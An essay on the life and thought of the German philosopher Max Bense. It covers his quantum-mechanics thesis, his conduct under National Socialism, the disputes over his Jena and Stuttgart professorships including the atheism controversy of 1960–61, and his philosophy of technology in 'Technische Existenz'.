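# Max Bense (1910–1990): career, books and the Stuttgart school

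## Physics, philosophy and early books, 1910–1945

Max Bense was a German philosopher and writer trained in mathematics and physics. He wrote about science, technology, art and semiotics (the theory of signs), and a loose circle of writers and early computer artists formed around him in Stuttgart. He was born in Straßburg on 7 February 1910, took his doctorate at Bonn in 1937, and then worked in industry and in a wartime laboratory. In 1945 he became curator, or chief administrator, of the University of Jena. He left the Soviet zone in 1948. The Technische Hochschule Stuttgart, a technical university renamed Universität Stuttgart in 1967, hired him as a guest professor in 1949 and made him an extraordinary professor in 1950 and a full professor in 1966. He retired in 1978 and died in Stuttgart on 29 April 1990.

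In Germany, a scholar who wanted to become a professor needed a habilitation as well as a doctorate. This further qualification was usually based on a second thesis and carried the right to lecture. The next rank was extraordinary professor (*außerordentlicher Professor*), and the highest was full professor (*ordentlicher Professor*), who held a chair. Bense completed his habilitation only in 1946, at Jena, when he was thirty-six. Why it took him so long is disputed.

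Almost none of Bense's writing has been translated into English, as Stewart notes in *The Higher Forms Are Also the Weaker Ones*, although scholars now often describe him as a neglected forerunner of media theory and the digital humanities. Much of the biography in German comes from Elisabeth Walther, who became his translator at Jena, worked with him for the rest of his life and married him in 1988. Bonitz (2024), in *Diskursive Unruhe*, a study based on Bense's papers in the literary archive at Marbach, dates their first meeting to 1946. Walther did not witness the earlier years, but she later had charge of his letters and diaries, so her account of that period is more than hearsay.

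### Cologne, Bonn and a first book

The physician Erwin Bücken, who had known Bense since school, gives a fond account of Bense's youth in *Frühes Begegnen mit Max Bense* (Bücken 1985). He describes a soldier's son whose family had to flee Straßburg in 1918, lived for some years on the plain near Magdeburg and then moved to the Cologne suburb of Nippes. The father was by then a postal official. Money was short and Bense gave private lessons. He and his friends met in a small bookshop, where they read their poems and plays aloud and criticised them harshly. Bense also brought up Kierkegaard, Nietzsche and Hegel at these meetings, along with Heisenberg's uncertainty relation and Wegener's theory of continental drift.

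Bense never quite chose between the arts and the sciences. According to Walther's *Die Entwicklung der Ästhetik im Werk von Max Bense*, before university he wrote poems, plays and radio pieces and passed the entrance examination of the Düsseldorf art academy. From about 1930 he studied mathematics, physics, geology and philosophy at Bonn; ZKM's *Max Bense* (2010), a short biography from the art and media centre in Karlsruhe, adds mineralogy and the University of Cologne. He kept writing for newspapers and radio as a student. Walther, quoted by Bonitz, counted more than 200 articles, reviews, travel pieces, obituaries and radio plays by the end of 1938.

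Bense's first book, *Raum und Ich* ("Space and I"), appeared in Berlin in 1934. Its first half deals with philosophy and natural science, and the second covers art, with chapters on mathematics and the beautiful, space and dance, and form and mind. In the second half, Bense claims that space is a basic form of expression for both mathematics and art, and that both begin with an act of choice, which the mathematician makes by conscious thought and the artist by feeling. He compares a single musical note to a single number, since he considers each meaningless alone. In his diary at the end of 1933, he called the book his *Quellwerk*, the work from which others would spring.

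Walther agrees, and finds in it early versions of the theory of signs that Bense would take from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce decades later. Her reading calls for some caution, because she specialized in that theory and knew how Bense's work later developed. In 1934 Bense was plainly interested in mathematics and art, but he did not yet have a method for joining them. As late as 1943, in a newspaper essay on literary style, he briefly considered whether style could be measured and decided that it could not. That essay, which Zittel (2019) reports in *„Geist ist wesentlich Form“. Max Benses Stilbegriffe*, fits badly with the idea that the first book led directly to the later work.

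### The thesis on quantum mechanics

Walther's *Max Bense's Informational and Semiotical Aesthetics* dates Bense's doctorate to December 1937. Biographical reference works name Oskar Becker as his supervisor. Becker was a suitable choice because he had trained as a mathematician, then worked with Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, and had written on the philosophical foundations of geometry and mathematics. The thesis, *Quantenmechanik und Daseinsrelativität*, was published in Cologne in 1938, which is why some bibliographies give the later year.

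In classical physics, a particle has a definite position and momentum at all times, while a wave is spread out in space. Experiments of the 1910s and 1920s upset this division. James Franck and Gustav Hertz found that atoms accept energy from colliding electrons only in fixed amounts, and Arthur Compton and Alfred Simon showed that X-rays knock electrons about as if the rays were made of particles. Clinton Davisson, Lester Germer and George Thomson found that electrons scattered by crystals produce diffraction patterns, as waves do. Quantum mechanics connects the two descriptions with the formula *p = h/λ*, where *p* is a particle's momentum, *λ* its wavelength and *h* Planck's constant. It also limits how sharply position and momentum can be fixed together, since the product of their uncertainties, *Δx · Δp*, can never fall below *h/4π*. The theory predicts the measurements, but nobody can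 picture the objects it describes, and its mathematics has no model in everyday experience.

Bense did not think this meant that physics had lost contact with reality. He took his reason from Max Scheler, a philosopher who had taught in Cologne until his death in 1928. (Bücken recalls that Bense, as a schoolboy, had cursed Scheler for his religious conversion but went on arguing about him.) Scheler's concept of *Daseinsrelativität*, roughly "relativity of existence", holds that kinds of object exist relative to the kind of being that knows them. A rainbow is a rough illustration. It is not a hallucination, since everyone standing in the right place sees it and a camera records it, yet there is no coloured arch in the sky apart from a viewpoint. The relativity belongs to the object's way of existing and is not a defect of the observer's judgement.

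Emter (1998), in *Der Mann, an den ich denke, wenn sich epistemologische Verwirrungen einstellen*, bases her reading of the thesis on this distinction. She points out that Bense insists several times that he is not a relativist about knowledge. His argument runs roughly as follows. Science never grasps its object directly, but represents it through signs. The frequencies and energy levels of atomic physics, for example, are constructions of thought, although something real outside the mind corresponds to them. The objects of physics are given at different levels of *Daseinsrelativität*, and each level needs its own symbols. The concepts of classical physics belong to one level and reach its limit in the atom, so physicists must find new symbols for the next.

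Bense held that classical physics stays true of the objects for which its concepts were made, so the new physics does not refute it. The two theories would clash if both were taken to describe the atom, because an electron that obeyed the classical laws would radiate away its energy and fall into the nucleus. He also did not regard the loss of a clear picture as a loss of reality. He had made the same point two years earlier in *Aufstand des Geistes* (1935) ("Revolt of the Mind"), which he presented in its subtitle as a defence of knowledge. He reasoned that if matter resists our habits of thought and forces us to find another language, something must exist that resists.

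That last step proves less than Bense wanted. Resistance is a good reason to believe that the world does not depend on our thinking, but it doesn't show which of several theories describes the world correctly. This is awkward for him because he also held that one can design infinitely many models of any phenomenon. He later answered, in a 1941 introduction to philosophy, that genuine knowledge is what anyone can check by repetition. This is a sensible rule for choosing between theories, though it doesn't particularly depend on Scheler. Emter wrote during the "science wars" of the 1990s, when physicists accused philosophers and sociologists of denying objective truth. She offers Bense as a way out of that quarrel, so she has good reason to stress his defence of objectivity.

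Zittel puts more weight on language. He thinks the early Bense was mainly concerned with how science can present what nobody can see, and he traces part of the answer to Kant, who had described how the mind gives a sensory image to an idea that no perception fits. Models provide such images in physics, while mathematics can manage without them. The young Bense was working on the same problem as a physicist and as an essayist, and he later carried the idea of levels of existence into his books on technology.

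### Why he did not habilitate

Bense did not habilitate before the war, although he had a doctorate and had published several books. One of the two explanations in circulation appears in Universität Stuttgart's *Zum Gedenken an Max Bense* (2000), the record of a ceremony for his ninetieth birthday. The rector, Günter Pritschow, said there that the habilitation required half a year at an *Ordensburg*, one of the castle-like schools where the Nazi party trained its future leaders, and that Bense was unwilling to do it. A footnote cites an unpublished draft by Walther as the source.

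According to the other explanation, Bense knowingly opposed *Deutsche Physik* ("German physics"), and his career suffered as a result. Two Nobel laureates, Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, led this movement. They rejected Einstein's theory of relativity as Jewish and disliked the abstractness of modern theory in general.

Neither explanation is backed by a document from Bonn, such as an application or a refusal. The first is plausible in outline, because rules introduced in 1934 required would-be lecturers to attend a camp and a political course before they could get a licence to teach. Six months at a party castle sounds like more than those rules demanded, and that detail may have been exaggerated in retelling. As for the second, Bense's views are not in doubt. His thesis argued that physics can do without pictures, which was close to the opposite of what Lenard and Stark wanted. But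 Bonn accepted the thesis in the middle of the campaign against modern theory, and nobody has shown that the same views then blocked his next step. The two explanations are compatible, but the camp is the better one because attendance was an actual requirement that Bense could have declined to meet.

### An opponent of the regime?

Biographical accounts often call Bense a declared opponent of National Socialism. The word "declared" is the difficulty.

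Some evidence suggests that Bense privately opposed the Nazis. Bücken writes that the Cologne friends were "completely unpolitical", to their own detriment, but hated the Nazis. He names three Jewish friends of the group, Fritz Ballin, Wolfgang Krebs and Hugo Platon, and says the Gestapo questioned several members, including Bense, because of these friendships. He doesn't date the questioning. He was writing for Bense's seventy-fifth birthday, in a journal Bense had helped to found, and he warns at the outset that memories hover between poetry and truth. Still, his claim about the Gestapo is specific, and he includes himself when he criticizes the group as unpolitical.

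*Anti-Klages* (1937), subtitled "On the Dignity of Man", opposed Ludwig Klages, who taught that the intellect is the enemy of life and of the soul. Bense had already attacked Klages's followers in *Aufstand des Geistes*, which Emter describes as a polemic against irrationalism and against turning away from scientific thought. *Anti-Klages* was published by the Widerstands-Verlag, the "Resistance Press" of Ernst Niekisch and his wife Anna. Publishing there was risky. Niekisch had called Hitler a German disaster in a 1932 pamphlet, and the Gestapo arrested him in 1937.

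*Anti-Klages* is uncertain evidence of Bense's politics. Niekisch was a radical nationalist who despised the Weimar Republic and looked to the Soviet Union for an ally against the West, so publishing with his press was not a sign of democratic views. Attacking Klages also did not mean opposing the state. Klages had admirers among the Nazis, but Alfred Rosenberg, the party's chief ideologist, publicly denounced him in 1938, so a reader loyal to the regime could enjoy the book.

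Bense kept publishing, with fourteen books under his name between 1934 and 1944, ten of them from 1938 or later. This count includes his printed thesis and the selections he edited. The books include popular science, two studies of Kierkegaard, a history of mathematicians' lives and a volume on "the nature of German thinkers". He also wrote until at least 1943 for the *Kölnische Zeitung*, a large daily paper that Bücken remembers as an intellectual refuge. He could not have had this career if the authorities had regarded him as an open enemy.

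In 1937, according to Zittel, Bense praised Hermann Weyl, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger in that paper as "stylists of the first rank". Weyl and Schrödinger had left Germany in 1933. Heisenberg stayed, and in July 1937 the SS weekly Das Schwarze Korps called him a "white Jew". Bense was writing about their prose, which made the praise safer, but he must have known that the three names were politically sensitive. The rule in his 1941 introduction that knowledge is whatever anyone can check is also incompatible with Lenard's belief that science depends on race.

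The hardest case is *Die abendländische Leidenschaft* ("The Western Passion"), published by Oldenbourg in 1938. Skowronski (2019), in *Max Benses Abendländische Leidenschaft (1938)*, used it to study how philosophy and politics were related under National Socialism, and Bonitz cites her work for the view that Bense belongs in the intellectual history of those years. When the Stuttgart Research Centre for Text Studies announced a workshop on Bense in 2018, it described his many writings from the Nazi period as hardly noticed until then and asked how they related to what he wrote after 1945.

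On this evidence, "declared opponent" is too strong. Bense seems to have disliked the regime, and in print he defended modern physics and reason when both had powerful enemies. He did so in language that editors and censors could pass, and he built a reputation as an author in the process. After the war this record both helped and harmed him. Bonitz finds a lasting distrust of him in both parts of Germany, which began because he had not emigrated.

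### Industry, the army and the Hollmann laboratory

In 1938 Bense went to work as a physicist at the Leverkusen works of I.G. Farben, the chemical combine. According to the Universität Stuttgart volume, he planned to leave for America in 1939, but the outbreak of war stopped him. If so, this is the clearest sign that he wanted to get away, but the speech gives no evidence of the plan. He went into the army instead and trained as a meteorologist in Berlin.

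Sources differ on his next post. According to Pritschow, he worked from 1942 as a physicist and mathematician at the "electromedical institute" of a Dr Hollmann, first in Berlin and then in Georgenthal, a small town in Thuringia. ZKM places him from 1941 in a "high frequency laboratory" in Berlin. These are probably two names for the same place, since Hans Erich Hollmann was a pioneer of microwave and radar technology who also worked on medical electronics. The difference in name matters more than the difference in date, because radar was war research and medical instruments may not have been, and neither name makes clear which Bense worked on. He was in Georgenthal when the war ended, and was briefly its mayor in 1945.

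## Jena and Stuttgart: two disputes over a professorship, 1945–1966

Bense was mayor of Georgenthal for a few months at most. In the winter term of 1945 he became curator of the University of Jena, in charge of its administration, just after the Soviet authorities allowed it to reopen. The post also gave him the right to lecture, which probably mattered more to him. According to Pritschow's speech in the Universität Stuttgart volume, he had never been able to picture himself in any profession other than professor.

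### Jena, 1945–1948

Bense took a public part in rebuilding the university. Bonitz examines two of his speeches, a lecture in a series of "democratic courses" on 9 December 1945 and an address for May Day 1946. May Day was a political holiday in the Soviet zone. By speaking at it as a university official, Bense publicly supported the new order, so he did not start out as its opponent.

In the same year the university's faculty of social pedagogy awarded him the habilitation, which he had not obtained before the war. It is not certain what he submitted. He probably habilitated cumulatively, on the strength of work already in print, since he had more than a dozen books to offer. The first volume of *Konturen einer Geistesgeschichte der Mathematik* ("Outlines of an Intellectual History of Mathematics"), published in 1946, is the other obvious possibility. He was running the university's administration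 at the time, which may also have helped. The university then made him extraordinary professor of "philosophical and scientific propaedeutics", which meant introductory teaching in both fields.

Two communists were important to Bense at Jena. He worked with Georg Klaus, a logician whom the Nazis had imprisoned and who shared his belief that philosophy should take mathematics seriously. Klaus later became the leading advocate of cybernetics in East German philosophy. Bense came into conflict with Walter Wolf, who had survived Buchenwald and ran education in Thuringia after the war. Party membership alone can hardly have caused the conflict, since Klaus belonged to the same party, but Wolf also had political power over the university, which Klaus did not.

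Bense left on the last day of the summer term of 1948. Before he went, he gave an extra lecture, open to students of all faculties, against the theses of the Soviet philosopher Georgy Alexandrov. Alexandrov was an odd target because, although he had been the Soviet party's head of propaganda, Stalin's chief ideologist, Andrei Zhdanov, had publicly attacked his history of Western philosophy in 1947 for being too lenient toward Western philosophy. Neither Pritschow nor Jörg-Rössler, in *How "Beauty" came to Stuttgart*, a history of aesthetics at the university, explains which theses Bense attacked, so it is hard to know how far the lecture challenged official doctrine. Its timing suggests that he had already decided to leave.

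According to Pritschow, Bense left because the communist dictatorship treated academic freedom no differently from the Nazi one. Pritschow, a university rector, gave this explanation in 2000, a decade after East Germany ceased to exist, and Bense may have put it differently in 1948. However, Walther studied at Jena in those years, so the university had a witness to ask. Bense left his possessions behind and had no new post arranged. The authorities in the East then attacked him in what Pritschow called the first "Bense case".

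Bense settled in Boppard on the Rhine, and in August 1948 he became vice-president of the Rheinisches Kulturinstitut in Koblenz, a cultural institute the French had founded in their occupation zone. He lectured around the Rhineland, wrote for a Mainz newspaper and worked for the new radio stations in Cologne and Baden-Baden while he looked for a university that would hire him.

### How Stuttgart hired him

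The search led Bense to Fritz Martini, who taught literature and aesthetics at the TH Stuttgart and wanted a colleague for a philosophy grounded in natural science. Martini invited him to lecture on a subject bordering philosophy and science or technology, explaining that this would make him known to the Senate, which decided on appointments. The TH then advertised the post. The three applicants were Bense and two men much better known as scientists, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics.

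Pritschow reported that the new professor must not have been a Nazi and had to be a Protestant and a Swabian, a native of the region around Stuttgart. Bense met the first two conditions. For the third, the physicist Ulrich Dehlinger argued that Bense counted as a Swabian because his birthplace, Straßburg, had once belonged to the Duchy of Swabia. The Senate chose Bense and the ministry agreed.

Pritschow told this story at a birthday celebration half a century later. It explains why Jordan lost, since he had joined the Nazi party in 1933, but not why Weizsäcker did. Weizsäcker had worked on the German uranium project during the war, but he never belonged to the party, he was a Protestant, and he came from a prominent Württemberg family, which made him Swabian without any appeal to the medieval duchy. On the stated conditions he was the stronger candidate. Martini's support is a likelier reason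 for the result, and it was generous, since he admitted to Bense that he could make little of an aesthetics built on formal logic.

Horst Thomé, dean of the philosophy faculty in 2000, recalled in the Universität Stuttgart volume that the Social Democratic politician Carlo Schmid could have helped Bense get a post teaching philosophy at Tübingen instead. Tübingen was a far more distinguished place for a philosopher than Stuttgart, but Bense thought it a cramped small town, and its humanities were historical in outlook and proud of their tradition. At a technical university, he could try to rebuild the humanities on what engineers and scientists knew.

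Bense began as guest professor of philosophy and theory of science in the summer term of 1949, in a department named for both the natural sciences and "educational subjects". Jörg-Rössler dates his extraordinary professorship to 1 October 1950.

### Philosophy at a technical university

In 1950 Bense and Martini founded the Studium Generale, a programme of general studies for students of all subjects, and Bense directed it in its early years. Several German universities set up similar programmes after the war. Pritschow said its purpose was to give engineers, after two wars fought with machines, a sense of humane values and of their responsibility to society.

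Bense took nearly the opposite view. He thought the humanities had fallen behind, since scientists had changed the world while humanists went on judging books that already existed. The Studium Generale could serve both purposes because it put the two kinds of student in one room. It also relied on its students. Helmar Frank, who had enrolled in mathematics and physics and first heard Bense in November 1951, took charge of its working group on rhetoric before finishing his degree.

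The TH could award doctorates only in engineering and the natural sciences, so a philosophy professor there could not train successors in his own subject. Bense and Martini also pressed for the right to award doctorates in philosophy, which the TH obtained in 1956. This right was one of the conditions for the school's change of name in 1967.

Bense gave his main lecture on Mondays at a quarter past five for almost twenty-five years, speaking from notes in a tiny spiral pad. Students of every subject came, along with art students and townspeople, and latecomers had to stand. He was not tactful, but by the mid-1950s the size of his audience in the state capital would have been enough to make him hard for politicians to overlook.

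### *Descartes und die Folgen*

In 1955 Bense published *Descartes und die Folgen* ("Descartes and the Consequences"), a tract against what he saw as the taste for myth in postwar German culture. That year he also lectured on Descartes and rationalism and started his own journal, *augenblick*. He had already accused German literature of a "theological emigration" in the subtitle of a 1950 book.

According to Thomé, the theory behind Bense's attack was provocative regardless of his bad manners. After 1945 many educated Germans looked for a heritage that the Nazis had not spoiled. They found it in Goethe, whose two-hundredth birthday fell in 1949, and in the idea of a "Christian West", which allowed West Germany to join its new allies while rejecting both National Socialism and communism. Poetry was supposed to console readers and answer ultimate questions. Conservatives defended these values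 against technology, the big city and materialism, although the country's new stability depended on industrial growth. Bense asked his contemporaries to want the technical world they were building and to organise it rationally.

Bense's manners did play some part, and he had enemies before any politician took an interest in him. Bonitz describes him as decidedly seeking publicity and knowing how to make strategic use of the extreme admiration and extreme dislike he aroused. The study also covers a break with the journal *Merkur* and has a chapter on Bense as "Supercartesian".

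His atheism was largely an argument about ethics. Günter Ropohl, later a professor in Frankfurt, was a second-term mechanical engineering student when he heard Bense lecture on "Problems of Ethics" in the summer of 1959. Ropohl wrote down Bense's thesis that God *must not* exist if a person is to realise an ethical existence. Bense published the lectures in 1960 as *Ein Geräusch in der Straße* ("A Noise in the Street"), the second part of *Descartes und die Folgen*, and reprinted the tract of 1955 as an appendix. His reasoning resembles that of the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre. People have to make the world they live in, and this burden is also their chance to make it reasonable and humane. If a God has already settled what is true and right, they can only obey.

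Catholic philosophers knew this type of argument and had a reply to it. Keilbach, in *„Postulatorischer" Atheismus?*, an article of 1957 that does not mention Bense, deals with Sartre and with the German philosopher Nicolai Hartmann. Hartmann's version has the clearest steps:

1. A human being is a moral person only if he decides freely.
2. If God existed, he would know every decision in advance.
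3. Such foreknowledge is incompatible with freedom.
4. Therefore there must be no God.

Keilbach calls this a postulate, a demand made so that something else can keep its meaning, and not a proof. He also denies the third step. Theologians had argued for centuries over how freedom and foreknowledge fit together, and in his view reason can show that both exist and why a finite mind cannot grasp how they fit together. Sartre held that another person's gaze turns me into a thing. Keilbach answers that knowledge requires something to be known, and that being known involves no hostility.

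The first objection to Bense is sound. Even if God's absence would be good for ethics, it does not follow that God is absent. But Keilbach himself notes that Kant argued in the same way for the opposite conclusion, when he demanded a God so that virtue would be rewarded. The appeal to mystery is weaker, since it asks the doubter to accept what he came to question. Bense's thesis makes better sense as a rule of conduct, that nobody may hand his responsibility over to God, than as a claim about what exists. Ropohl calls it "ethical atheism".

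Christoph Hubig, who held the Stuttgart chair in theory of science in 2000, explained in the Universität Stuttgart volume that Bense took the pairing of doubt and proof from Descartes. A proof holds only within the field for which its terms are defined, and a finite human being can always step outside that field and doubt. Bense called his position existential rationalism, and he counted theologies among the ideologies that use power to prevent such doubt. Ropohl cites a passage in which Bense places this rationality above both "the myth of Christianity and the dictatorship of the proletariat".

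The authorities in Württemberg had punished a professor over religion before. In 1844 Friedrich Theodor Vischer, who later held Stuttgart's first chair of aesthetics, gave an inaugural lecture at Tübingen that his Pietist enemies denounced as mockery of the Church. Jörg-Rössler recounts that they appealed to the king, and that the authorities barred Vischer from teaching for two years.

### The campaign of 1960–1961

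In 1960 the Senate of the TH voted unanimously to ask the state's minister of education to make Bense a full professor. The fullest account of what followed is Ropohl's lecture "Der Fall Bense" in the Universität Stuttgart volume. Ropohl was Bense's student, took part in the events and still despised the other side forty years later. He calls them "party Christians" and ends by attacking the university policy of his own day, but he takes most of his quotations from newspapers and a student magazine of 1960 and 1961.

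In December 1960, remarks by Autenrieth, a senior civil servant responsible for universities in the ministry, became known. At a semi-public discussion evening of the governing Christian Democratic Union (CDU), he had said that one chair at the TH had a "strong slope towards the East" and that the ministry had refused to promote a certain professor because of his writings against religion. Autenrieth then partly denied this, and the government answered the opposition's questions evasively.

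Other Christian Democrats went further. A district committee accused the professor, without naming him, of sympathy with the Soviet system and quoted him as saying that he had never been a democrat, except perhaps of the East German sort. Ropohl dismisses the quotation as an invention. The state's prime minister, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, later chancellor of West Germany, complained that someone at one of its universities was speaking about the state in a "corrosive, nihilistic and atheistic" way. He asked whether a democracy could tolerate people who taught and worked against its foundation. Ropohl replies that Kiesinger had belonged to the Nazi party from 1933 to 1945.

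The students saw this as an attack on academic freedom, but nobody had named Bense, and defending him by name would have meant admitting that the description fitted him. In January 1961 they called a general assembly, which Autenrieth attended. He told them that atheism was among the East's most dangerous weapons against the West. When that failed to persuade them, he attributed the refusal to the professor's low standard, which enraged the professors present. Finally, he objected that a lecturer had called the words "I am the way, the truth and the life" a formula unworthy of human beings. Autenrieth, a lay member of the regional Protestant church's assembly, said that he had only one conscience, whether as a Christian or as an official.

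Ropohl then stood up, said the quotation was out of context, and read the whole passage aloud from *Ein Geräusch in der Straße*, giving the author and title. In the passage, Bense links the claim to a monopoly of truth with the claim to power. Autenrieth replied that he had not understood it, and the audience laughed. He can be heard on a tape recording whispering to the chairman that the name Bense had come up and that he did not want that.

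The context shows that Bense objected to the power that comes with owning the truth and was not simply insulting believers. But a Christian who took those words as the centre of the faith could still rightly feel attacked.

Autenrieth and Kiesinger also made an argument, though their innuendo has tended to hide it. East Germany promoted atheism and put pressure on its churches. Many Christian Democrats believed that democracy rested on Christian foundations, and that Germany had seen under Hitler what happened without them. They thought a state-paid professor who taught thousands of students that God must not exist was undermining the state. They could even cite the constitution, under which freedom of teaching does not release anyone from loyalty to it.

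The argument fails at the step from atheism to disloyalty. Under the same constitution, nobody in public service may be disadvantaged for belonging or not belonging to a creed, and Autenrieth had openly given Bense's writings on religion as the reason for the refusal. Bense had also fled the East in 1948, which counts against the alleged slope towards it. By Ropohl's account, the CDU eventually had to concede that freedom of teaching covered atheism too, and the affair ended Autenrieth's career. Bense kept silent until it was over. He restated his position in *Ungehorsam der Ideen* ("Disobedience of Ideas"), which Ropohl dates to 1962 and bibliographies to 1965.

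Thomé called Bense the only philosopher whom the state parliament had discussed twice. One discussion took place at the sitting of 2 March 1961. The other may have been the opposition's earlier question to the government, but Thomé gave no date. At the March sitting, Walter Krause, a Social Democrat, proposed a second chair of philosophy so that students would hear more than one view. With this compromise, the government could promote Bense and also give students an alternative to his views.

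Robert Spaemann, a Catholic philosopher from Münster, was the man meant to counter Bense, and people in Stuttgart soon nicknamed him the "Anti-Bense". The Christian Democrats discovered too late that he belonged to the Catholic left at the time. Kiesinger is supposed to have remarked, using a German proverb, that they had made the goat the gardener.

The ministry withheld a promotion from Bense, but no dismissal proceedings are on record. The closest thing to a call for his removal was Kiesinger's question whether a democracy must put up with such people. The claim in some later accounts that Bense nearly lost his chair goes too far.

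As late as 1971, Informationen, a bulletin of the Catholic diocese of Rottenburg, published an article titled "Bense and those who call themselves mature Christians".

### 1963 or 1966?

The university has published two dates for Bense's full professorship. Pritschow gives 18 May 1966 and adds that this was sixteen years after the appointment of 1950, so the year is not a misprint. Jörg-Rössler gives 23 March 1963 and connects the professorship with a newly founded chair of philosophy and theory of science.

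The earlier date fits the events better, because Ropohl places the promotion together with the second chair that Krause had proposed in 1961, and Spaemann took up that chair in 1962. But both dates are so precise that they probably refer to separate acts, perhaps the award of the new chair in 1963 and a formal change of rank in 1966. Only the certificates of appointment could settle the question.

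The first known request to promote Bense from extraordinary professor dates from 1960, so the ministry's political delay lasted about three years, or six at most. That is shorter than people often suppose when they blame the uproar of 1955 for his long wait. The 1955 tract may have discouraged the TH from asking sooner, but there is no evidence that it did.

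## Bense's books on technology, cybernetics and thinking machines

In 1949, the year he began teaching at a school for engineers, Bense published *Technische Existenz* ("Technical Existence") in Stuttgart, a book of essays about the technological world. Its title essay contains much of what he later said about technology. Stewart, who introduced an English translation of the essay, points out that Bense wrote it before he came across cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He first published on cybernetics two years later. He therefore fitted computers into a view of technology he already held.

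### *Technische Existenz* (1949)

Bense begins by claiming that people live in a technical world of their own making. By technology he means a net of "visible and invisible functions and relations", a phrase Hubig quotes in the Universität Stuttgart volume, and not just machines. Someone who switches on a lamp, for example, relies on a power station, a grid, a tariff and a trained staff without seeing any of them. Bense calls this net the hardest reality there is, although people sometimes mistake it for nature or culture.

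Bense also thinks people cannot go back, because the process that produced the technical world is irreversible. This separates him from two schools of his time. Phenomenologists in the line of Husserl hoped to bracket everything accidental and so recover the mind's original relation to things, but Bense thinks the technical world has made that impossible. Existentialists described the world as a possibility that a person sketches and may postpone, whereas Bense's technical world already exists, whether or not anyone chose it. Stewart calls technology, as Bense presents it in this essay, a "historical a priori". Kant's a priori forms, space and time, are conditions of all human experience in any period. Technology arose in history, but it too comes before anything that a person living now can think or do.

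The claim holds better for technology as a whole than for particular technologies. No country could feed its cities today without industrial farming and transport, but airlines gave up hydrogen airships after the *Hindenburg* burned in 1937. Bense goes on to ask for limits, which assumes that some technologies can be given up.

Many educated Germans disliked the technical world, and Bense agreed that it was often hard to live in. But he thought their "intellectual discomfort" did nothing to make it habitable, and that people first had to understand how it had come about. Hubig criticises the same people more harshly. He argues that postwar humanists separated culture, where they located all values, from a civilisation they considered merely technical, and that this separation had itself helped produce the barbarism their values were supposed to prevent.

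A theory of how thought becomes technical reality might help people stop mourning older pictures of the world. Radio illustrates the kind of transition Bense had in mind. James Clerk Maxwell wrote down equations for electromagnetic waves in the 1860s, Heinrich Hertz produced the waves in a laboratory some twenty years later, and by the 1920s families were arranging their evenings around broadcasts. Bense wanted an "archaeology of the technical world" that would trace such stages dispassionately and find where and why each older picture of the world stopped working.

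In a 1990 essay in ZKM's collection, Rul Gunzenhäuser, a computer scientist who took his doctorate with Bense, stresses how much Bense expected of theory. It was to take the place that ceremony and convention had held in earlier civilisations, so that if it decayed, the technical world would decay too. Bense admitted that nobody had such a theory yet. In his view, people had built a world they could not master intellectually.

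Bense calls this situation technical existence. He uses "existence" for a being that knows its own condition and works on it tirelessly in order to be at all. A person gets by in the technical world as a specialist, but has a life of the mind only if he also understands the whole in which he functions. Bense therefore asked for two kinds of education at once, one to train people for their place in the technical world and one to keep alive their ability to produce ideas, whether technical, artistic, ethical or religious. He wanted to add a "technical-social" idea of education to the Christian and humanist one.

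Martin Heidegger thought this kind of programme was part of the problem. He wrote to Bense on 30 August 1949, in a letter that Bonitz reproduces, and four years later, in his lecture "The Question Concerning Technology", he scoffed at the wish to get technology "intellectually in hand". Bense had used almost the same words in *Technische Existenz*, but the phrase was common, so Heidegger may not have meant him. For Heidegger, technology is primarily a way in which things appear to us, as stock to be ordered and used. The Rhine, dammed for a power station, appears as a supply of water pressure. He thought that people who try to master technology treat it the same way, as something to manage, and so never escape this way of seeing. He recommended composure, by which he meant using technical devices while staying inwardly free of them.

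The cover of *Die technologische Bedingung*, a collection edited by Hörl, quotes both Heidegger and Bense. Heidegger says that the meaning of the technical world conceals itself. Bense says that we must interpret, describe, paint and judge the things we distrust, because there is no other way to escape their oppression. Heidegger did find a gap in Bense's plan, since people could have a complete theory of how ideas become machines and still not know which machines to want. But Heidegger's composure doesn't help them choose either, and Bense is more useful to an engineer who has to decide about a dam, because he at least gives the engineer something to find out.

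### The limiting ethos

Bense wrote that people could perhaps still perfect their world but were unable to perfect themselves for it. In his view, ethics had fallen behind technology, and even two world wars had not changed that. He wanted a technical ethos that recognized both the possibility that technology destroys itself and the limit of what it can make real. Beside the tablet of morals, which restricts what we do, he proposed a tablet of technology, which restricts which technical ideas we carry out. He called this a "limiting ethos".

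Bense had two reasons for it. The first goes back to *Daseinsrelativität*, the idea from his thesis that kinds of object exist relative to the being that knows them. As Hubig explains it, theoretical physics had moved beyond practical understanding, so engineers were building on partial knowledge. The second reason is fragility. A village with ten wells can lose one, whereas a city with a modern waterworks depends on a few pumps and the people who understand them. Technical structures become more sensitive as they become more perfect, and Bense expected this to force restraint on their makers.

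That expectation is the weak step in the argument. Fragility is a good reason for restraint, but the people who profit from a dangerous plant are often not the ones who would suffer if it failed, and nothing forces them to hold back. The ethos is also very general. Neither Hubig nor Gunzenhäuser quotes Bense naming a device that nobody should build, although he was writing four years after Hiroshima.

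Hubig thinks Bense meant to go beyond restraint. He distinguishes Bense from Hans Jonas, who in 1979 built an ethics of technology on caution for the sake of future generations. Bense had learned from Kierkegaard to see ethics as self-limitation, but he rejected Kierkegaard's leap into religion and kept the aim of making the world habitable. Stewart devoted a lecture to this double attitude. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Encyclopedic Minds* (2021), which announced the lecture, Bense saw technical invention as both a condition of human existence and a threat to it, and responded with the ideal of an "encyclopedic intellect" that combines quantitative and qualitative reasoning.

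### Existential rationalism

*Technische Existenz* closes with the essay "Existentieller Rationalismus", and in December 1951 Bense wrote a manifesto on the same idea for the first issue of *Aufklärung*, a Gelsenkirchen journal. The phrase combines trust in proof with concern for the individual, mortal person, two attitudes that most philosophers of the day thought incompatible.

Geometry shows how proof and choice can fit together. In Euclid's geometry, anyone can prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. On a globe, they add up to more. For example, a triangle with one corner at the North Pole and two on the equator, a quarter of the way round from each other, has three right angles. Euclid's proof is still correct in its own domain, but a navigator still has to choose which geometry to use. Bense concluded that mathematics itself rests on choice and decision and so belongs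 to finite beings. He admired Leibniz's dream of a universal mathematics as a tool but rejected it as an ideology.

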